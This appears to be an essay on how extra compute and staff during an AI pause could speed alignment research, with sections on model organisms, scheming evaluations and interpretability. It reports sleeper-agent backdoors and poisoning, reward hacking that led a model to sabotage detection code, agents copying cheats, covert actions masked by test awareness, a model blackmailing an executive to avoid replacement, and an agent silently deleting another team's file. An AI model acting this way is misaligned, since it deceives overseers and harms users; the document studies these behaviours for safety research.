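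Soares has also argued that the best alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many would not finish in a quarter of the time. Each new person with a strong vision tends to start a separate programme, which assistants can speed up perhaps twofold. If every programme took 30 years, adding more would not bring a solution sooner. Soares acknowledges that real programmes differ in length, so adding more helps a little. It could help more than that. If programme lengths are spread evenly between 10 and 50 years and all programmes eventually succeed, then on average a single programme takes 30 years, the quickest of four takes 18, and the quickest of 39 takes 11. Extra programmes also help if most are worth very little and a few are worth a great deal, because more attempts are more likely to include one of the valuable few.

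Several readers disagreed with *a note about differential technological development*. One objected that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can speed up a lot when many people join, as it does in wartime. The reply was that alignment is nowhere near a well-specified engineering problem, but that an enormous number of engineers could help in parallel once someone has worked out how to do it in principle. Both sides seem to agree that a surge would help once the work becomes engineering, but they differ on how much of alignment has reached that stage.

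Another reader doubted that alignment needs a complete theory. They thought practical methods might be good enough for AI of about human ability, which could then help align the next generation, provided that developers held back stronger models until the methods were ready. AI 2027's slowdown ending is similar. A third reader pointed out that people can prioritize serial work only if they know which work is serial, and they may have to do some of the parallel research to find out. In interpretability, for example, Soares treats the study of a particular mind as parallel work, but a reader noted that working out how to interpret this kind of model at all may be serial.

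Fast AI researchers complicate the argument, because the 25 serial years are years at human speed. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland compare imaginary AI companies with different amounts of serial time, staff and compute. They argue that if a company with much less time and fewer researchers, but the same total compute, would make much less progress, then one with many automated researchers working much faster should make much more. Their inference is more convincing for speed than for headcount. By Amdahl's formula, cutting the staff of a 70% parallel project to a tenth makes it 7.3 times slower, but multiplying the staff by ten makes it only 2.7 times faster. Faster thinking also shortens serial steps that consist of thinking, but it doesn't shorten a three-week training run.

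### Greenblatt's exponent of 0.6

Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, has estimated how much AI labour would speed up safety research. The estimate comes from rough working notes for the alignment roadmap published with the AI 2040 plan. According to a comment in *ai 2040 plan a*, the roadmap assumes much less lead time than the main plan.

The estimate covers the stretch from AI that speeds up the labour in AI research threefold to AI that speeds AI research up fifteenfold. Greenblatt expects safety research to go about three times as fast, on average, during this period. In one version he assumes that

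speed-up of safety research = (speed-up of AI research)^0.6

A speed-up of 3 then becomes 1.9, and a speed-up of 15 becomes 5.1. The geometric mean of 1.9 and 5.1 is 3.1, which matches his average.

Greenblatt argues that AI labour should help safety research less than capability research because safety research is more confused and its results are harder to verify. But he also argues that safety research gets more out of labour, relative to compute, so it should gain more when AI makes labour plentiful. For example, if labour had a weight of 0.7 in safety research and 0.4 in capability research, with a σ of 1, ten times the labour would multiply safety output by 5.0 and capability output by 2.5. He thinks the difficulty of verifying results outweighs this advantage. He expects safety research to fall somewhat further behind once AI passes the fifteenfold mark, because it will be hard to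 get the systems to do their best work while keeping them under control.

Greenblatt's exponent of 0.6 is not based on a dataset, and the results are sensitive to it. A fifteenfold speed-up of AI research becomes a 3.0-fold speed-up with an exponent of 0.4 and an 8.7-fold one with 0.8. A six-month pause would therefore be worth about 18 months of safety research at the normal pace with an exponent of 0.4, 31 months with 0.6, and 52 months with 0.8. His notes also treat judgement and research taste as an input separate from labour and compute. If these remain scarce while AI labour multiplies, they will limit how fast research can go.

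A single exponent for the whole field also hides large differences between research areas. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* points out that most forecasts treat AI research as one category. It rates research areas on seven factors, including how easily people can verify results and whether compute or labour is the bottleneck. If AI research went 15 times as fast, an area with an exponent of 0.9 would go 11 times as fast, and one with an exponent of 0.3 only 2.3 times.

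*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* questions the conclusion, which some people draw from such speed-ups, that safety work done now hardly matters because AI will do most of it at the critical moment. If human and AI contributions add up, ten units of early work make little difference next to a thousand units of later AI work. If they multiply, because the early work establishes what the AIs should test and how to recognise a good answer, then doubling the early work doubles the final result. In that case, a surge would be worth much more to a field that had prepared for it.

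### The doubling of the NIH budget

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, nearly doubled between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen studied the consequences in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008).

Adjusted for biomedical research prices, the increase was 66%. Those prices must therefore have risen by about 16% in five years, somewhat more than consumer prices did. Higher prices used up part of the money, but most of it paid for additional research activity.

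Freeman and Van Reenen found no dramatic increase in high-quality research. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept rising steadily, without noticeably speeding up after 1999. Between 1995 and 2005, biology and medicine did not gain a larger share of American scientific papers, although they had gained a larger share of the country's basic research budget. These findings are consistent with a λ well below 1 but are far from proving it. Paper counts are a poor measure of importance, some results take longer than a few years to appear, and nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen say it is hard to tell whether slower budget growth would have produced more research.

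The harm is easier to see in researchers' careers. Freeman and Van Reenen explain it with the accelerator model, which economists normally apply to investment in machines. If 10% of a field's researchers leave each year and the field grows from 1,000 to 2,000 people over five years, it has to hire about 380 people in the fifth year, 180 to replace those who leave and 200 to grow. If the budget then holds steady, the field needs only 200 hires in the sixth year, so openings fall by almost half without any budget cut.

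By 2007, NIH's budget was 10.9% below its 2004 peak in real terms. It was still nearly 50% above its 1998 level by Freeman and Van Reenen's own figures, so they overstate the fall when they write that it "largely undid" the doubling. But laboratories had taken on many more postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates), who now competed for too few permanent positions. NIH cut the number of lead researchers in its own laboratories by 9%. From 2003 to 2006 it also gave out 20% fewer new grants, while scientists sent in more applications. About a quarter of applications had succeeded during the doubling. By 2007, grant winners were writing roughly two proposals for each award, and Freeman and Van Reenen suspect that the competition pushed people towards safer topics. The economist Adam Jaffe reached a similar conclusion in *Double research funding?*. He supported more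 money for research but thought the rapid increase had hurt scientists.

Freeman and Van Reenen recommend gradual growth because the costs of adjusting rise faster than the speed of the adjustment. Under the quadratic cost curve that many economic models use, squeezing five years of growth into one makes it five times as expensive. They accept that a sharp increase is sometimes right, and an approaching danger would be an obvious case. They suggest that institutions put part of each grant into a reserve to support researchers when spending levels off.

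Like the research NIH funds, alignment research depends on experienced people, who take years to train and have to supervise everyone else. A surge within weeks would also leave much less time to adjust than NIH's five years did. The comparison is weaker for compute, because chips need no training and a company can move them to other work the next day. A surge mainly of chips would therefore avoid the hiring and career problems. NIH also spread its money over thousands of laboratories that chose their own questions, while a company could direct its researchers towards a few urgent ones.

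### A crash programme that worked

The American vaccine programme of 2020 is an example of a surge of resources in a field that was ready for it. Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus in January. Within days, Moderna and NIH had settled on a vaccine design, and the first volunteer received a dose in mid-March. In May the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which committed more than $10 billion to several competing vaccines. Regulators had authorised two of them by the end of December, although new vaccines usually take many years.

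The money saved time largely by letting serial steps run in parallel. A manufacturer normally waits for trial results before it builds up production, since most candidates fail. The government paid companies to manufacture doses while the trials were still running, and accepted that it might have to throw some away. It also backed several candidates at once, so that one failure was less likely to end the programme. But the trials still had to run until enough participants had caught the disease, and the US regulator wanted about two months of safety data after the final dose. More money could shorten the first wait by recruiting more volunteers, but not the second.

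Most of the difficult research was already done. Work on earlier coronaviruses had identified the protein that a vaccine should target and a way to hold it in the right shape. Other researchers had spent decades making messenger RNA usable as a medicine. Everyone also agreed that success meant fewer cases in the vaccinated group than in the placebo group. The programme was not responsible for all of the progress, since Pfizer developed its vaccine with BioNTech without the government's development money, although Pfizer did have a large advance order.

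By contrast, billions of dollars of research had not produced a licensed HIV vaccine by the time the coronavirus arrived. In 1984 the US health secretary had hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years. The same laboratories and many of the same scientists worked on both viruses, but they did not know what to build for HIV. It mutates very quickly, and people's immune systems almost never clear it, so researchers had no natural recovery to imitate.

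Some alignment work resembles the development of coronavirus vaccines in that it has candidate methods, a way to test them and a queue of experiments. A company could train models with five methods at once and prepare the next round of experiments before it knew which method worked best. But unlike a virus, which behaves the same way inside a trial as outside it, a scheming model may behave well only because someone is testing it. On that problem, alignment researchers may be closer to the position of HIV researchers in 1984.

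### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety had its own surge of funding in 2022. That February, the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX opened the FTX Future Fund, which hoped to give away at least $100 million within the year to AI safety and other causes meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund held an open call and also gave budgets to outside "regrantors", who could recommend grants within their own networks. By the end of June, its staff counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

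As FTX collapsed, the fund's whole team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Grantees could no longer safely spend even the money they had already received, because FTX's creditors might try to get it back. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, decided to return the $1.25 million it had received.

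The episode shows that a determined funder can commit money to hundreds of projects in four months. It provides almost no evidence about research output, because the fund existed for less than nine months and many projects had barely begun. Cash also pays for people's time and some rented computing power but, unlike a company's internal surge, gives no access to an unreleased model.

The Future Fund's sudden end applies more directly to a surge inside an AI company. The fund's grantees depended on one source of money, and the surge would depend on one management's decision. A pause might last three months or a year, and the company can reverse it within a day. If it did, someone who had given up a university post to join the work would be in much the same position as those grantees, unless the company had guaranteed their salary and computing power beyond the end of the pause.

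## Test environments, deliberately misaligned models and training experiments

Much of alignment research consists of training a model, putting it into test situations and counting how often it misbehaves. A team that has already built its tests can use new chips the same day, but how much the team learns depends on whether the tests resemble real use and whether the models behave the same way in both.

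### One experiment, step by step

To test whether a training method can remove bad behaviour that a model shows only in certain situations, a team first needs a model with that behaviour, called a model organism. In the best-known example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Such work aims to learn how misalignment arises and whether anything removes it. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, discussed this work in the AXRP podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024).

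The team then applies the training method without showing the model the trigger (here, the year 2024), because developers would not know what triggers a real schemer. Afterwards, the team tests the model with the trigger present.

| Step | Main input |
|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour and argue that it resembles the real danger | Judgement |
| Write examples of the behaviour and train a model on them | Engineers, some chips |
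| Check that the model has the behaviour and is otherwise normal | Engineers, some chips |
| Apply each candidate method at several strengths | Chips |
| Test every resulting model in situations that its training left out | Chips, once engineers have written the situations |
| Compare with untreated models and decide what the difference means | Judgement |

Researchers can plant misaligned behaviour by contaminating a small share of a model's training data. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that 1–5% was enough to make models dishonest in other domains.

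A method that ruins the model will also remove its bad behaviour, so the team has to measure ordinary ability too and count a method as successful only if that ability survives. Some deliberately misaligned models also lose their trained behaviour after almost any further training, so the team needs a comparison model that received the same amount of harmless training.

A thorough version might use four base models, three ways of planting the behaviour, five methods, four strengths and three random starting points, which makes 720 training runs. The runs can all be done in parallel. With enough chips for ten runs a day, they take 72 days, and with ten times the chips, about a week. If designing the organism takes six weeks and analysing the results takes two, that increase in chips shortens the whole project from 128 days to 63, while unlimited chips would shorten it only to 56.

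Smaller experiments can mislead. *Sleeper Agents* reported that standard safety training failed to remove the planted behaviour. A replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that the outcome depended on the model and that some effects ran the opposite way. For example, models that learned the behaviour together with reasoning about it kept it longer in the original, but seemed to lose it sooner in the replication. The researchers concluded that deliberately misaligned models are more confusing than they had thought and that each result needs testing under many variations. With ten times the compute, researchers could have run many of those variations in 2024.

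AI companies also have the staff for such work. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), more than 500 full-time-equivalent people adjust models' behaviour by further training, mostly in the teams that turn raw models into products. Many of them would have less to do during a pause, and they already know how to run large sets of training jobs. Control research, which looks for ways to get useful work from a model that may be working against its developers, also needs good test environments and could use some of the same engineers.

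### Three kinds of misalignment analogy

More staff and chips help less with the first step in the table, choosing what to build. In his notes for the AI 2040 roadmap, Greenblatt expects most of the work in this area to be constructing good misalignment analogies, his broader term for model organisms. He distinguishes three kinds and guesses how much of the area's value each will provide.

| Kind | What it is | Share of the value |
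|---|---|---|
| Naturally scheming model | It schemes although nobody trained it to, perhaps after a process that researchers rigged to make scheming likelier | 3/6 |
| Model trained to act like a schemer | It learned the behaviour from examples or follows instructions to behave that way | 1/6 |
| Abstract analogy | It doesn't scheme, but shares some property with a schemer | 2/6 |

Greenblatt has low confidence in these shares, and expects researchers to move towards whichever kind turns out to be most promising.

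Models trained to act like schemers are the easiest to produce in bulk, but they may be so unlike a real schemer that results don't carry over. The Alignment Forum post *two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* lists signs of this. Simple probes can detect sleeper agents, and ordinary training can make the smaller ones stop responding to their trigger. Some other models are trained to show an ability only when given a password, and training them on a few weak examples can bring the full ability back. Real scheming may be just as easy to remove, or it may be harder to remove because these models' trained behavior is shallow. Building many more models of the same type would not show which is true. If a company judged its surge by the number of deliberately misaligned models it built, it would probably spend most of the money on the kind that Greenblatt values least.

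To study a natural schemer, researchers have to catch one, and a capable schemer would try to prevent that. They can start by studying lesser misconduct. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 real cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs. Eighteen of the catalogue's incidents came from METR's own capability evaluations. An AI company could search far more material, because it holds the logs of its own training runs and internal agents. Giving more reviewers access to such logs would help this work more than additional chips would. However, an agent that lies about one task may not have a lasting hidden aim.

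Abstract analogies let researchers study scheming without first catching a model that schemes. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* studies a model that voices conservative views only when it is confident that the user is conservative. Like a schemer, it behaves differently depending on what it believes about its situation. Training against the unwanted behaviour on a small, narrow set of examples made it much rarer in general, but only partly because the model became less inclined to flatter conservative users. The model also became less likely to state that such users were conservative.

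In a real schemer, the first change would correspond to better aims, and the second to keeping its aims but doubting that it had found a safe opportunity to act on them. A count of bad actions would be the same in both cases. The researchers could tell them apart because they had thought to measure the model's beliefs as well as its behaviour. More compute would let others repeat the experiment on hundreds of ingrained habits, though someone would still have to argue that each habit resembles scheming in a way that matters. Greenblatt thinks the variety of habits may eventually make abstract analogies more useful than models trained to act like schemers.

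### Models that learn to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to a natural case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means passing the check on a task without doing the task properly. The team gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real training environments where they knew such cheating was possible.

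The model was never rewarded for anything worse than cheating, but once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved elsewhere too. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in those, but it still misbehaved as an agent. A small change to the training worked much better. When the model was told that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, it still cheated nearly every time, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Arb Research lists this technique, inoculation prompting, as a separate research area.

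With ten times the compute, the team could have repeated the training on other models and with less rigging, to see how often ordinary training produces the same result. Outside researchers would have gained more from access to the unfinished model and the environments than from extra compute. They had neither, and results from substitutes would have been less informative about how Anthropic trains its models.

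Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

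Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These differences are so large that running ten times as many agents would hardly change them. Access to the models' training would have been more useful. Vaid's experiments show that exposure causes cheating, but finding out which part of training makes a model susceptible would require training versions that differ in that part and running the same experiments on each. A company could do this during a pause, starting with Vaid's design.

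### Training models not to scheme

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tried to train two production models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions. A model acts covertly when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Their method, deliberative alignment, gives a model written principles and trains it to reason about them before it acts. The team used this method because OpenAI already had it, although it did not meet all of their own criteria for an anti-scheming method.

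The team tested the models in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The same method largely stopped a model with a deliberately planted hidden goal from pursuing that goal, but further red-teaming still brought out misbehaviour. A talk on the project, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, likewise reports a large reduction but not complete prevention.

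Detecting a fall in the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% takes about 60 independent runs of each model, using the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Telling 0.4% from 0.2% would take about 12,000 runs of each model. A surge of compute therefore becomes more valuable as the methods improve, because rarer misbehaviour takes more runs to measure. Even low rates matter when a model is widely used. A model that acts covertly in 0.4% of tasks would do so 4,000 times a day if it did a million tasks a day.

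Ten times the compute would also have let the team compare deliberative alignment with several alternative methods, if other researchers had them ready. Apollo Research already had unusual access, since few outside groups get to retrain a company's production models. Without OpenAI's cooperation, it could have tested o3 but not retrained it.

Cheap trials make it easy to test many variants of a training method, and a team that does so can overfit to its tests. Suppose a team tests 100 variants in 1,000 runs each, and every variant has a true misbehaviour rate of 1%. The average variant will misbehave ten times, but the luckiest will typically misbehave only about three times, so it will look more than three times as safe as it is. With 1,000 variants, the luckiest will typically misbehave only about twice. Repeating the test on the best-scoring variant can show whether its result was luck.

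A repeat doesn't help if the training has taught the model something peculiar to the tests, such as being honest whenever a task mentions an audit. To detect this, the team needs new situations, preferably from people who haven't seen the old ones. Greenblatt's roadmap proposes keeping whole types of test out of training for this purpose. But such a test becomes less independent each time researchers use its results to choose their next variant. If researchers run ten times as many variants during a surge, they will use up fresh tests faster, so it would help a company to have a stock of unused ones before the surge begins.

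### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave well because it has noticed that it is in a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell. It collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on conversations, and agents can do more damage. The models that companies would study in a pause are much more capable than these models from 2025.

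Schoen and colleagues found that their models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test of alignment. The models took fewer covert actions when the researchers made them more aware of this, and more when they were made less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested caused part of the fall in covert actions to 0.4%.

A simple calculation shows why more runs would not answer this. If a model recognises a share q of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves at a rate m in the rest, then

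measured rate = (1 − q) × m

A model that behaves well in the 90% of tests it recognises and misbehaves in 4% of the rest will have a measured misbehaviour rate of 0.4%. Running ten times as many tests would reduce the margin of error but leave the rate the same. Test awareness could explain the whole fall in o3's rate of covert action, from 13% to 0.4%, only if the trained model recognised about 97% of the situations in which the untrained one had acted covertly. That seems unlikely for a model of its generation, so the training probably did some good. This argument would be weaker for a model that recognises almost every test.

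Ten times the compute would mainly have given Needham's team more models and more transcripts. Access to records of real use would have been more valuable, because test writers can best imitate real work if they can see plenty of it. AI companies hold those records under promises of privacy to their customers. Before a surge, a company could settle the terms for using them. Records of its own staff's work with agents would be easier to use, and they come from the setting in which a scheming model could do the most harm to the company's research.

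Researchers also disagree about what artificial scenarios can prove. In 2025 staff at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming with attempts decades earlier to teach apes language. They argued that those attempts failed partly because researchers relied on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls and never settled what would count as success. One disputed case was an Anthropic study in which models in a fictional company blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Hubinger replied that Anthropic had prominently described the study as a stress test that did not represent normal use. Greenblatt felt that critics were lumping his own work in with weaker studies.

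With a surge of resources, researchers could quickly run the missing control experiments. For each scenario, they could test versions in which the model has no motive to deceive, or in which the instructions leave no doubt about what the developers want. Researchers would also need to agree on which pattern of results would count as scheming, and they could work towards that before any extra chips arrive.

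### Counting cheats on a large scale

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The company keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, which had to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

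| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Adding a model to the table takes as few as 125 runs (25 scenarios with five repeats). The results are accurate enough to distinguish models at the top of the table from those at the bottom, but not to rank models next to each other. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

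Whether more runs would narrow that interval depends on how the cheating is spread across scenarios. If a model cheats in 4% of runs in each of the 25 scenarios, five repeats per scenario give a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and fifty repeats cut it to 0.6. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 also averages 4%. But if the 25 scenarios are a sample of all the tasks it might meet, the standard error is about 3.9 points however often Gray Swan repeats them. To learn more about this second model, Gray Swan would need new scenarios, written by people who can think of new ways for a task to go wrong.

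Researchers also have to detect the cheating. AISI, the British institute, used an AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions, and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. Because the monitor may still miss cases, AISI treats its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm every successful cheat that its own tool found. It warns that the counts reflect what the tool detected rather than how any model behaves. Human confirmation limits how far such testing can grow. If a monitor flags 1% of 100,000 runs and a person needs ten minutes to check each flagged run, the review takes about 170 hours, or a month of one person's work. At the same rate, reviewing a million runs would take that person ten months.

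*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in existing coding tasks so that a program can tell for certain whether an agent took one. Counting cheats then requires only computing power. Researchers can also vary how much the prompt's warning reveals about the planted cheat, to test whether a general warning prevents cheats that its writer didn't foresee. But the method can't count cheats that nobody planted, which the most capable models are most likely to find.

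Red-teaming can also grow quickly, with money and volunteers as the main inputs. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants in a month-long contest with AISI in spring 2025 made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave and succeeded 62,000 times. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per success. In a contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in 12 days and succeeded 157,308 times. If Gray Swan counted attempts the same way both times, the daily number rose about eightfold. Only 1,179 participants in the later contest succeeded at all, so recruiting ten times as many people would not produce ten times as many skilled attackers. Developers also have to work out which successes share a cause, then fix each cause without making the model refuse harmless requests.

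A cheating rate doesn't measure how serious the cheating is. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on hacking tasks took banned shortcuts. When AISI asked them afterwards whether they had cheated, they called it wrong less than half the time. Some cheated knowingly. The Decoder's *every frontier ai model tested by britains safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out. AISI warns that the harm could grow even if the cheating rate stays constant, because more capable models may find cheats that do more damage and are harder to detect.

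The rate also doesn't explain why models differ. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Anthropic may have trained the later model on better-designed tasks or penalised cheating more heavily, or Opus 5.5 may be better at noticing when it is in a test. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, nearly the full range in the table, so differences between companies explain only part of the spread. To find the cause, researchers would have to run the 25 scenarios on versions of a model saved at different points in its training, then retrain it with one ingredient changed at a time. Gray Swan has the scenarios and the companies have the saved versions, so an agreement to share them would be needed. It would take little effort to make in advance, and a company could then use its spare chips for these experiments in the first week of a pause.

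## Interpretability and readable chains of thought

A model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested, so researchers also look for evidence in its internal activity and its chain of thought. A surge in resources could speed up the study of internal activity, but whether the chain of thought is informative depends more on how a company built and trained its models before the surge.

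### Four ways to look inside a model

Each layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token the model processes. Many concepts correspond to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across these numbers. The more closely the activations match the pattern, the more strongly the concept is present.

A probe tests for one concept. To build a probe for harmful requests, researchers record a model's activations on a few thousand harmful and harmless prompts. They then choose a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones.

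A probe finds only what its makers thought to look for. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to discover concepts that nobody had listed. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries, or features, from a large dictionary. Its training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where h is the activation, ĥ is the version rebuilt from the features, and λ sets how strongly training favours using few of them. With few active at once, each feature should ideally stand for one recognisable thing, such as a question mark. People or AI systems name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

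An attribution graph estimates which features caused a particular output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve a sum with a code tool that the auditors had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's output. The model had apparently worked out the answer before it called the tool. Each graph covers one output, and in 2025 Anthropic said a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for even a short prompt.

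Verbalisers are language models that describe activations in words. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues uses two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label the activations. A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that the oracle is also a fine-tuned copy of the model it interprets.

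| Method | What more compute adds | Access it needs | What still takes a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Very little | Activations | Deciding what to detect and finding reliable examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | More features, layers and models | Activations | Working out which features matter |
| Attribution graph | More outputs traced | Activations and gradients | Interpreting each graph |
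| Verbaliser | Better descriptions of more tokens | Weights, to train the copies | Confirming the descriptions by other means |

Ordinary customers of an AI company get none of this access. If a surge gave outside researchers chips but no access, they would have to use the chips on models with public weights.

### What a larger field got from sparse autoencoders

The number of interpretability researchers has already surged once. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in 2025, describes the field growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Many of them worked on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

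In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Nanda's team, tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests even when a jailbreak (wording that gets around a model's safety training) disguised them. They trained their detectors on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected SAE features to have an advantage on the unfamiliar examples, because a detector built from a few real concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

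The opposite happened. An ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Extra training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on activations rebuilt by the SAEs than on the originals, so the SAEs had lost relevant information.

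The SAEs did help the team clean its data. One feature responded to question marks and revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by checking punctuation. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can also find such flaws, and that adding SAEs to other probes brought no consistent improvement.

Better scores in training did not guarantee better tools either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Nobody has a list of true features to check against in a real model. The DeepMind team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), where it expressed regret for spending much of 2024 on improving how accurately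 SAEs rebuilt activations with few features. The team thinks testing SAEs on practical tasks would have taught it more, sooner. With ten times the chips in 2024, it would probably have trained larger SAEs and improved a score it no longer trusts.

The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misalignment in Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran, and the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method. The experiment needed very little compute, but it also needed access to the model's internals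 and people who knew how to intervene on them.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to this approach, arguing that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs around a practical benefit and asking how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that rewarding methods for beating a benchmark will select those that improve a number without explaining the model. Both objections matter more over ten years than over a three-month pause. The DeepMind team limits open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task to validate what it has found, and new staff could follow that routine. By contrast, the team doesn't know how to overcome some obstacles to completely reverse-engineering a frontier model, such as persistent errors in SAEs, and Nanda has called the most ambitious version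 of the field "probably dead".

### The case for scaling

The best argument for giving interpretability more chips is that the 2025 results came from testing one method on tasks that suited its competitors. Probes do well when researchers have thousands of labelled examples, but an auditor looking for a hidden aim has none and doesn't know what the aim might be. Verbalisers could help in that case, and extra compute can go directly into training them because the training is scored automatically.

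Unlike SAEs, NLAs also became more useful as their scores improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs on three Claude models and found that, on all five of their tests, the descriptions became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on one test.

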